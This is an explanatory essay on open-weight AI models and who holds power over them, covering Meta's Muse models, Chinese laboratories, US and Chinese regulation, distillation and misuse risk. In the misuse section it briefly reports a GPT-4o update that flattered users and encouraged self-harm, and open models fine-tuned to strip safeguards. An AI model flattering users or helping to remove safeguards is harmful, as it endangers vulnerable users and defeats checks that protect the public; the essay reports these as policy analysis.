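Whether Meta did what Zuckerberg warned against depends on whether selling access to a model counts as keeping it. A laboratory that uses a model only internally gets all the benefit. Outsiders can't use the model, test it or learn from its answers, and may not know it exists. If the laboratory sells access, customers can use the model, test it and learn from its answers within the laboratory's terms, but they don't get a copy.

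Muse Wonder passes the test if the warning covers only internal models. This reading fits Zuckerberg's reason for the warning, that nothing could check a single superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic have models of similar ability, so Muse Wonder isn't in that position, whether or not Meta releases its weights. But OpenAI and Anthropic also sell access to their models, so on this reading Zuckerberg can criticise them only for the models they haven't put on sale. Meta has such models too. In October he told the Financial Times that Meta was already working on its next model, NDTV Profit reported.

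About five weeks before Muse Spark Open came out, Zuckerberg called it extremely dangerous for competitors to train more advanced models without releasing them, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026). He has not made clear whether "releasing" means selling access or publishing weights. If the warning covers every powerful model whose weights a company withholds, it applies to Muse Wonder as much as to ChatGPT.

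The first reading is fairer to him, but it leaves out how easily a company can stop selling access to a model. If Meta found that Muse Wonder could greatly speed up its research, it could close the service and keep using the model itself. Customers would lose Wonder at once, and the best Meta model they could be sure of keeping would be Muse Spark Open.

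## How do Chinese laboratory leaders use the argument?

Many people who want their own copy of a capable model now choose a Chinese one. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in it suffered, and in Raschka's comparison of December 2026 the best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the best American one. If releasing weights spreads power, Chinese companies are responsible for much of that spread. Their leaders talk more about staff, customers and cloud computing than about who should control AI, and don't usually describe their releases as a way to spread power.

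Of the Chinese laboratory leaders, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has explained his views at the greatest length. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates an interview he gave in July 2024. A leaked transcript covers a four-hour talk that he apparently gave to investors in May 2026. The Low Down, which published part of it in English, warns that Liang hasn't confirmed the recording. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says the leak reportedly made him so angry that he paused a new funding round. The talk is therefore probably genuine, but some of the figures and phrases in the transcript may be wrong.

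### Staff, customers and cloud sales

In 2024 the interviewer asked how DeepSeek could protect its innovations if it gave them away. Liang answered that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, and that OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's real protection was a team that kept learning. He also said researchers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one." According to the machine-translated quotations in kuber.studio's *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, he told the investors that open source and low prices give employees a sense of accomplishment and hold the company together.

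Podcast notes on Brapodd apply this explanation to other Chinese laboratories. Publishing lets researchers take credit for their work, which helps them change jobs. It also brings their employers publicity, developers and recruits.

Liang also talks about shared progress. In 2024 he said that China had spent thirty years using technology developed by others and should become a contributor "instead of freeriding." According to the blogger Koutian Wu's *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026), Liang told investors that he is willing to help even competitors, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai). He hopes other companies will run DeepSeek's models.

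He sees little risk in sharing the models because he thinks few others will run them as well as DeepSeek does. Even if DeepSeek told others everything, he says, they would find its models hard to run and very hard to run cheaply. This limits how much control DeepSeek gives up when customers download a model, since those who spend more on their own computers than they would on DeepSeek's service may go back to paying DeepSeek.

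Liang says he sets prices so that a batch of equipment pays for itself in about ten months. A server that lasts five years would then bring in six times what it cost, before other expenses. He could charge more, but he believes that companies that try to take most of the profit will lose to those that take less. He also expects only three or four serious developers to survive in China. He is therefore forecasting low prices from a handful of competing companies, which would be good for customers but would fall far short of everyone holding AI.

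Alibaba's leaders are more openly commercial. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, told a Singapore forum in 2025 that free models mean innovation isn't confined to the largest technology companies, according to Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba Group's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that he said in February 2026 that companies that only develop models have trouble making money from open ones, but a company like Alibaba or Google can make money elsewhere, for example by selling cloud computing. This fits the prediction by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, that five or six cloud platforms will run the world's AI. Alibaba hopes that giving up some control over its models will help it gain control over the computers that run AI.

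### The shortage of chips

"Money has never been the problem for us," Liang said in 2024. He said the problem was the American bans on shipping advanced chips to China. He didn't directly say that DeepSeek published its models because of the bans, but he related both to what he called an ecosystem. He thought Nvidia led because a community of Western engineers and companies had worked together, while Chinese chip projects struggled with second-hand information. When the interviewer asked whether DeepSeek would ever close its models, he said no, because building a strong technical ecosystem mattered more. Published models give Chinese chipmakers advanced software they can use to test and improve their products.

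Scarce chips also give a company a more immediate reason to release its model weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked compute. Once Moonshot released the weights, other companies could serve the customers it had turned away. Moonshot may have had other reasons for releasing K3, but a company with spare compute would have gained less from doing so.

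### Who says that open models prevent American dominance?

Liang does not make the argument. He doesn't give it as his reason for publishing weights in either the interview or the leaked talk. He does say that OpenAI thought it could "monopolize the world" and will meet many challengers, some of them Chinese. But he is predicting that cheaper companies will win customers, and he would presumably say the same wherever OpenAI was based. OODA Loop reproduces a description of Liang's view of AI as a tide that "no single company can ever own," but those words are a commentator's, not Liang's.

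Tsai comes closest to making the argument. In Singapore he said the real contest was between open and closed models, not between nations. Caixin's *In AI Pitch, Alibaba Chairman Urges Europe to Look Beyond U.S. Tech* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he told a conference in Paris that European companies should avoid depending too much on American platforms, and recommended open models such as Alibaba's Qwen. This is an argument against American dominance, but it also serves the commercial interest of Alibaba, which competes with those platforms. A French bank that moves from Microsoft's cloud to Alibaba's still depends on a large foreign company. It gains independence only if it runs Qwen on computers that Alibaba doesn't control.

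Publishing weights is not enough to show that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, or the leaders of Z.ai make this argument. Before releasing K3, Moonshot posted a notice on Hugging Face, *Upcoming release* (2026), that advertised the model's design, skills and size. In January 2026, Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, warned that open releases might make people think China had caught up with the United States when the gap could be growing.

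### The Chinese government's version

The Chinese government makes the political argument that most of the company leaders avoid. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI and offered to share Chinese technology, particularly with developing countries.

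A year later Xi Jinping, China's top leader, opened the same conference himself. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, describes the speech and the founding of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi repeated China's commitment to open-source AI and said that AI should not undermine "the cultural uniqueness of other nations." Johanna Costigan, one of the specialists, thinks he aimed that line at countries without leading laboratories of their own. She doubts that Beijing would always live up to it. Taiwan is building a language model from its own government data and minority languages to depend less on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

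| Speaker | What openness is for | On dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek, 2024 and 2026 | Staff pride, shared research, a technical ecosystem | Expects cheaper rivals to stop OpenAI from monopolising AI |
| Joe Tsai, Alibaba, 2025 and 2026 | More applications, and more cloud customers | Tells Europeans not to rely too much on American platforms |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba, 2025 | Making Qwen the system others build on | Expects five or six cloud platforms worldwide |
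| Li Qiang, Chinese government, 2025 | Sharing AI with other countries | Warns of an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies |
| Xi Jinping, Chinese government, 2026 | International cooperation under government rules | Says AI should not erode other countries' cultures |

The state and the companies disagree more about control than the table suggests. ChinaTalk noticed that the dangers of very advanced AI never came up in Liang's four-hour talk. Rebecca Arcesati writes in the DigiChina forum that Xi, by contrast, used his speech to mention the risk of losing control of AI, for the first known time. She adds that Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable," a word that can also refer to political control or a preference for Chinese technology.

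A government can't recall weights that people have downloaded, which is a problem if it wants AI to be both open and controllable. Kendra Schaefer, another of the specialists, expects Beijing to keep supporting open releases for now, but to require more testing before release and set stricter rules on what companies may publish. She also thinks the popularity of Chinese models gives Beijing a rare chance "to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack," meaning the models and the chips and software they run on. Li's warning about a few countries controlling AI would also apply to that outcome.

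### How people received Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before the Shanghai conference opened. Two days later, Beijing's city government published *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), which claims that K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is the largest open model in the world and nearly as intelligent as the leading closed ones. DigiChina calls the timing "seemingly coordinated" with Xi's speech. It may have been coordinated, though any Chinese company with a new model would want to announce it that week.

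Kimi K3 immediately ranked first on a public leaderboard for building web pages. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 1.4 percent that Friday. K3 wasn't the only cause, since the shares were already falling. K3 also set off the debate in Washington that led to the industry letter on open weights.

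American companies disagreed about K3, sometimes internally. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism," but OpenAI signed the letter at about the same time. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), Michele Catasta, the president of the software company Replit, said that K3 was very good at design and that Chinese models might help bring prices down.

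K3 itself put limited pressure on prices. It cost $15 per million output tokens, more than three times as much as GLM-5.2 ($4.40) and seventeen times as much as DeepSeek V4 ($0.87), according to prices in Fortune (2026).

Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and three pieces of its training software. Other developers could therefore run K3 and learn something about how Moonshot built it.

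### How many people use Chinese models?

Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to spring 2026, according to a Hugging Face report cited by Huanqiu, a Chinese state media site. In February, DeepSeek had the most followers of any organisation on the platform and Qwen had the fourth most, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026).

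Download counts overstate some kinds of use and understate others. A student who tries a small Qwen model one time adds as much to the count as a bank that runs it for a year, and automated systems may download the same files repeatedly. But a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

Examples from American companies give a better idea of what people do with the models:

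- **Airbnb** began using Qwen in 2025. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called it good, fast and cheap, according to Fortune (2025).
- **Cursor** used Kimi to help build Composer 2, its coding agent.
- **DoorDash**, a food delivery company, gives Kimi K2.6 what its technology chief calls "lower-level work."
- **Thinking Machines**, an AI laboratory founded by former OpenAI staff, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

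The last case is the most interesting for the argument about power, because an American laboratory used a Chinese model to build a competing one. DoorDash's choice suggests that it uses other models for harder work and that losing Kimi would therefore be a minor problem. These are only four companies, and none has said how much of its AI work depends on Chinese models.

Many Chinese businesses and government bodies connected DeepSeek to their systems after it released R1 in early 2025. ChinaTalk thinks much of this was a fad, though some customers stayed. ChinaTalk reasons that these customers must be paying for DeepSeek's own service, because a company that runs the free weights owes DeepSeek nothing. Liang told investors that revenue from businesses might reach several hundred million dollars in 2026. So even in China, where DeepSeek is best known, a good deal of its use comes through a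 service it controls.

### Does dependence move from American to Chinese companies?

Customers who rent access to a Chinese model instead of running it themselves can remain dependent on a foreign company. If a hospital in Nairobi replaces ChatGPT with DeepSeek's service, it pays less but has no more control than before, and its patients' records go to a company under a different foreign government.

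If the hospital downloads the weights, neither DeepSeek nor Beijing can stop it from using them. But the hospital probably still runs them on chips that Nvidia designed, perhaps in an American company's data centre. A Chinese model can therefore take business from OpenAI without taking any from Microsoft's cloud. In his notes on the transcript, Koutian Wu argues that cheap models may also strengthen Microsoft, Google and Salesforce in office software, because these companies already hold customers' email, files and accounts and can choose whichever model costs least.

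The Chinese laboratories need American technology too. Liang says four Huawei chips do the work of one Nvidia chip. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, which at that rate would equal about 4,000 Nvidia chips. Liang said DeepSeek needed them less than its competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips," and that it bought from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware. He expects Chinese chip production to fall short for about three more years. While the shortage lasts, other countries can hardly become dependent on a complete Chinese stack, since China can't make enough chips for its own laboratories.

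Chinese companies also withhold models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, keeps its main model closed, and Liang told investors that he couldn't see what ByteDance gained from this. In July 2025, Alibaba Cloud vice-president Ye Jieping said the company had opened Qwen models of every size and type, according to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). Two months later, when Eddie Wu compared Qwen with Android, Alibaba was selling its largest new model, Qwen3-Max, only as a service, as Meta did with Muse Wonder.

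DeepSeek has been more consistent. Liang says the model DeepSeek publishes is the same one it runs for customers. But accounts of his future plans differ. Kuber.studio reports that he refuses ever to switch to closed models, while in Koutian Wu's translation he says only that DeepSeek's strongest model "may also be open-sourced." Customers who plan to rely on DeepSeek for years would be safer assuming the weaker promise.

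### Can users remove the censorship?

Rules China issued in 2023 require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values." Companies can comply with a filter that blocks or deletes a chatbot's answers about, say, the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, or by training the model itself to refuse or to repeat the official version. People who download the model don't get the filter, which stays on the company's computers, but they do get the effects of training, which are in the weights. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested.

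Someone who has a model's weights can try to train out its censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity used tens of thousands of prompts, far more than the "light fine-tune" that Zuckerberg told Patel would not be enough, but this was far less work than building a new model. Perplexity didn't need DeepSeek's permission, and anyone could then download the result.

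Retraining fixes only the problems that people know to look for, and people who use DeepSeek's own app can't retrain the model at all. Perplexity's experts could list the well-known forbidden subjects, but a slight bias in how a model describes a border dispute or a trade policy is much harder to notice, and nobody can find it by reading the weights. An insurer sorting flood claims can probably ignore such a bias, but a newspaper or a school should test the model carefully or use another one.

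### What can Beijing do to the laboratories?

Liang told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent" if DeepSeek can't support itself. But the funding round DeepSeek completed in May included 1 billion yuan from the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, according to Sinocism (2026). Liang put in 20 billion yuan, while the state-backed fund's contribution was about 2 percent of the money raised and would buy about 0.25 percent of the company at the reported valuation.

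The government doesn't need shares to influence DeepSeek. ChinaTalk warns against taking Liang's remark literally, given how much pressure the Communist Party could put on a small laboratory. The government can also decide what Chinese companies may release. Arcesati notes media reports that it might limit access to Chinese open models, but she can't tell whether officials are worried about safety or about giving away Chinese technology.

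Supporters of open weights have a strong reply about existing models. If Beijing banned further releases, Hugging Face could keep using its copy of GLM-5.2, and Perplexity's retrained R1 would still answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Beijing would have no more power over those copies than Zuckerberg has over a downloaded copy of Muse Glimmer. For most users, this is a better guarantee than any closed American service offers.

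Releasing one model's weights doesn't guarantee that the next model's weights will be released. An insurer can reduce this risk by testing models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, since these companies compete and one may publish when another doesn't. That protects it if DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, changes his mind or Moonshot runs out of money. But all four companies answer to the Chinese government, so the insurer also needs a model from outside China to protect itself against a decision in Beijing to restrict releases.

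## Can open models limit governments as well as companies?

The Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from publishing new models, but neither it nor the US government can recall the copies people already have. Open models might therefore protect people from oppressive governments as well as from powerful companies.

In his August essay on Meta's website, Zuckerberg warns that if governments gain too much power over individuals, the result could be a "totalitarian state." He starts from the liberal idea that people naturally hold all rights and give some up only to protect the common good. He thinks everyone should likewise have a superintelligent agent, and that governments should restrict its use only when "truly required."

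In this part of the essay, he relies on the agent's private mode, which even Meta couldn't see into, and doesn't mention open weights. But Meta would run the agent, and a government can give Meta orders. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new users in Britain after the British government reportedly demanded access to the data. To avoid that kind of pressure, people need a model that no company runs for them.

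### What downloaded weights protect against

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its closed models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

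A hospital in Munich that used Fable 5 would have lost access that evening because of a decision in Washington. If the hospital had been running an open model on its own machines, there would have been no provider the US government could order to cut off access. No provider would have had the hospital's questions either, so officials could have demanded them only from the hospital.

The weights protect the hospital much less from German authorities, who can inspect its computers, fine it or order it to stop. A private person is harder to control. A government can cut off a million users of a closed service with one order, but it has to find the people who run downloaded models. This gives real protection to a journalist with a good desktop computer, but most people use apps, which governments can restrict through app stores. In 2017, Apple complied with Chinese rules by removing apps from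 its Chinese store that helped users get around censorship.

Governments can also download open models and run them on many more computers than a citizen can. A police force with everyone's phone records gains more from a model that reads quickly than a citizen with only her own. In a post on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret for China's army and security ministry. Publishing other models would not prevent that.

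In 2024, Meta exempted US national security agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, from Llama's ban on military uses. An agency can run Llama on a classified network where Meta can't see how it's used. A company that sells a hosted model can refuse a government customer or cut it off later, but Meta gave up most of that power over Llama when it released the weights. Open models can therefore remove a company's check on the state, as well as a tool the state could use.

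### Early copies for the US government

Zuckerberg wants leading laboratories to give the US government "intermediate training checkpoints" of new models and provide engineers to help use them. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training. Officials could use it to find and fix weaknesses in, say, the software that runs power stations before criminals had an equally capable model.

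He thinks delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models get ahead, so he prefers early cooperation to a fixed review that starts when a model is finished. Early cooperation would give the government time to prepare without making the public wait.

Governments already see some models before release. Anthropic says it spent the weeks before Fable 5's launch testing the safeguards with the US government and Britain's AISI, among others. Under Zuckerberg's plan, the government would get access earlier and would use the models as well as test them. The order of 12 June shows why a company might want to settle officials' worries before release. But early access may not be enough, since the government took part in testing Fable 5 and still restricted it.

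Zuckerberg doesn't say how far ahead the government would be. Suppose it receives a nearly finished model three months before the public. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates, the government's model could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as the best model on sale. People who rely on open models may be another four to eight months behind, so the government's model could handle tasks 2.4 to 4 times as long as theirs. An earlier checkpoint would give a smaller advantage at first because more of the model's training would remain. But the government would also get each later model early, so it would keep its lead.

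Zuckerberg accepts that the government may need "some period of advantage" over everyone else. He also says his plan wouldn't cause "an imbalance of power," although in the same essay he calls a two-month lead over a competitor incredibly valuable.

Zuckerberg could answer that a state has to be stronger than criminals to protect anyone, and that individuals are safe if courts and elections control how it uses that strength. The plan needs those controls, because a model that finds a flaw in a power station's software can also find one in a journalist's phone. An agency that gets into the phone can read what she types before the private mode encrypts it. Zuckerberg doesn't say which agencies would receive checkpoints, how long they could keep them, or whether they could use them for surveillance. Congress could limit the checkpoints to teams that repair software and require officials to delete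 them once the public has the model. Without such rules, the plan favours the government over individuals. The plan also does nothing for people in Brazil or Germany, who can't vote in US elections.

### Control through chips

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened the export controls on advanced chips, which Zuckerberg supports. Under the new rule, suppliers need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, or 750 of its older H100s.

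That limit mostly affects companies that want to build new models. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them would need a little over seven months to supply the training compute Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, and about 53 years for Grok 4.

The same rule can affect people who only want to run a model. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, but US companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. A bank in São Paulo that wants its own server may have to wait for US permission, while an exempt American cloud company with a data centre nearby does not. The bank can still run smaller models on ordinary computers, but for the largest ones, the rule makes it easier to rent from an American company than to use its own hardware.

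Congress may go further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in December that three chip bills were to be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. One would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of some closed models' weights but excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. The government never enforced it, and the Commerce Department rescinded it in November 2026. By then, officials were more worried about open models coming into the United States.

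ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays an Axios report on how the Trump administration might discourage American companies from using Chinese models. Axios published the report four days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The options included official cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases. Officials had also considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to those listed.

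Later that week, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of building a system to distil American models on a large scale undetected. He also said the company had obtained servers with Nvidia's latest chips, according to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* identifies the distilled model as Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP." Moonshot denied the accusation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026).

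Moonshot may have distilled Fable and still done most of the work on K3 itself. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Dean Ball of OpenAI, which has its own complaints about distillation, doubted that the practice could explain K3's performance.

The industry responded to talk of restrictions with its open letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, which didn't sign, of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei rejected the accusation. A Tech Policy Press article criticizing the letter's supporters agreed that a ban would be "a terrible idea" but said that this was no reason to exempt open models from rules on reducing risk.

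As of 20 November, the US government had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies over the dispute, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026). Officials were considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

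That day, two House committees called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and the sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress that would impose part of this ban.

| Measure | Whom it affects | Latest reported status in 2026 |
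|---|---|---|
| Ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies | Federal staff | In force |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and companies that sell them software | Introduced on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department and its suppliers | Proposed |
| Public disclosure | US companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |
| Sanctions or Entity List over distillation | Chinese developers | Threatened in July, not imposed by 20 November |
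| Limits on remote access to chips | Chip suppliers and data centres | Issued on 16 November |

The Senate proposal also covers models derived from the listed Chinese ones. It could therefore stop the Defense Department from using R1 1776, even though Perplexity made that model to remove DeepSeek's censorship.

### Is distillation learning or taking?

Distillation matters to the argument about power because it helps trailing developers catch up. If they can train their models on the answers of a leading closed model, its owner's lead is shorter, and people who rely on open models get an equally good one sooner.

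Zuckerberg calls this learning. He points out that all AI models derive from human knowledge, and that it would be odd if a laboratory could learn from millions of writers but nobody could learn from the laboratory. The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) call it theft. They report that federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models.

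The two sides are partly talking about different things. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its own model, and its licence for Muse Spark Open lets others distil that model too. Nobody in this dispute objects to either. Zuckerberg's principle that people can learn from anything they can observe doesn't settle whether they may lie to observe it. But the leading closed laboratories generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing ones. If governments enforced those terms strictly, honest developers couldn't distil these laboratories' models at all.

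Distillation also weakens the chip controls that Zuckerberg supports. Amodei notes that it takes much less compute than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese laboratories build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Zuckerberg wants American developers to be free to distil, but if that principle is as general as he says, it also applies to Moonshot.

Closed laboratories can make distillation harder without new laws. Zhou reports that Anthropic said in October it had cut by 90 to 99 percent the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract, and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic put its false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent. If that rate applies to accounts, a service with ten million honest customers could wrongly flag up to 10,000 of them.

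Ball thinks open models could eventually give governments more power. As Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) summarises his argument, open weights discourage companies from investing in new frontier models until the state provides AI as "digital public infrastructure." The article argues that he misunderstands how markets create value. So far, Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba have funded open models with money from advertising, chips and cloud computing. Ball's fear is more plausible in China, where the House committees say state funds and subsidised compute help sustain loss-making developers. A state that pays for most new models could influence what they refuse to do, even if it couldn't recall them after release.

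### Whom would a ban affect?

A ban on Chinese open models would work best against businesses that obey the law. An American insurer running GLM-5.2 on its own computers would have to stop, even though it has the weights, because a regulator could fine it and its customers could sue. The insurer would pay more for a closed model or use an American open one, which might not be as good. Amodei says such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but would do nothing about criminals.

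Even among businesses, officials would have trouble finding every case. The House committees warn that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. An insurer might buy claims software without knowing it contains a Chinese model.

Individuals would be much harder to stop. The government could order Hugging Face to remove the files and American hosts to stop serving them, which would deter most people, but anyone who already had a copy could still run it and pass it on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, according to Slashdot, that the government could limit its own purchases but that a complete ban is "ultimately impossible."

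Foreign states would lose little, since China's army doesn't need American permission to use a Chinese model and a ministry in Kenya could still download one. Putting the developer on the Entity List doesn't stop releases either. Z.ai, which the House report calls Zhipu, published new weights while on the list. The United States could even lose influence by restricting its own open models. An article in Just Security argues that this would push other countries towards Chinese models, because most governments and universities can't afford to build their own.

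Chinese officials have more power over these models than American officials do, because they can act before release. On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding AI models to the country's list of export-controlled technologies. Companies already have to register some transfers while the ministries consider comments, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It isn't yet clear when publishing a model counts as exporting it, and Moonshot still released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. If Beijing starts refusing permission, Americans will lose access to new Chinese open models even if Washington doesn't ban them.

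## Does releasing weights spread danger more than power?

Once people have downloaded a model, no government can take it back. That helps both a journalist hiding from the state and a would-be terrorist. Critics of open weights think the terrorist gains more, because it takes far less to do harm with a model than to gain influence with it.

### The misuse argument

The argument has five steps:

1. The developer cannot withdraw the weights.
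2. People who have the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. The developer cannot see what anyone does with the model.
4. One attack may take a single copy and modest hardware, while running a bank, a ministry or an army takes thousands of copies working at once.
5. So a release does more for attackers than for people who want a share of power.

The first three steps have good support. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month and could not have been taken back. The paper also reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable the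 safeguards. Altered open image models, which didn't need to be frontier models, are already the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, also leads the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which makes the same three points. It adds that when a site such as Hugging Face removes a model, many casual users can no longer find it, but a determined person can get a copy elsewhere.

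Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has compared publishing the weights of big models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. He means that the cost of training keeps dangerous models away from most people, and that releasing the weights removes this barrier. The comparison leaves out that nearly everyone who downloads a model wants it for ordinary work. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues more narrowly that some models likely to arrive soon could be so dangerous that developers should not publish them, at least at first.

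The fourth step compares how much computing different users need. Four Mac Studios running Muse Spark Open at 36 tokens a second produce about 3.1 million tokens a day, which is plenty for one person planning a fraud. An insurer whose two thousand employees each use a million tokens a day would need about 640 of these four-machine sets, costing roughly $24 million. The free download therefore provides most of what the fraudster needs but only a small part of what the insurer needs.

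In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect the danger from the very largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of compute and skill. But if one such group removes the safeguards and publishes the altered copy, others need only the hardware to run it. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai wrote the framework together. Z.ai publishes large open models, so it has a stake in the question.

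The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses judging a release by its "marginal risk," the danger it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. A model adds little if a criminal could easily learn the same things elsewhere. But small additions accumulate, even when no single release looks alarming. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10 percent over the one before, the total risk is about 2.6 times what it was.

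*Beyond the Binary* warns that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence that open models are safe. It is surely some evidence about the models people already have, but much weaker evidence about far more capable ones.

### What Amodei grants to open weights

Dario Amodei accepts much of the case for open weights in his post of 27 July 2026 on Anthropic's website. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good." He agrees with the industry letter that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases." His first worry is that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the United States has, whether or not they publish them, and his second is that open-weight models will be misused.

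He doesn't accept the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants developers to find out by testing each model before release.

Critics such as David Sacks think Amodei is protecting Anthropic's business. But The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* notes that Amodei has also warned about Anthropic's own models, and that those warnings helped bring about US restrictions on them. That makes his position harder to explain by commercial interest alone.

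### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

Zuckerberg expects universal access to favour defenders, because they have more compute and more people looking for weaknesses to fix. In the essay on Meta's website, he adds that superintelligence will eventually make most of the world's code "verifiably secure."

Until then, a lot depends on how fast people install patches. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch and get it onto every affected machine. AI can speed up the first two steps much more than the third.

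Suppose a closed model can first find a flaw in hospital scanners in January, and the manufacturer starts on a repair at once. AISI put open models four to seven months behind on hacking, so they would first be able to find the flaw between May and August. If every hospital has installed the repair by March, attackers with open models will be too late to use the flaw. If testing and installation take nine months, they will have two to five months to use it. The lag has shrunk since 2025, and AISI warns that defenders have less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

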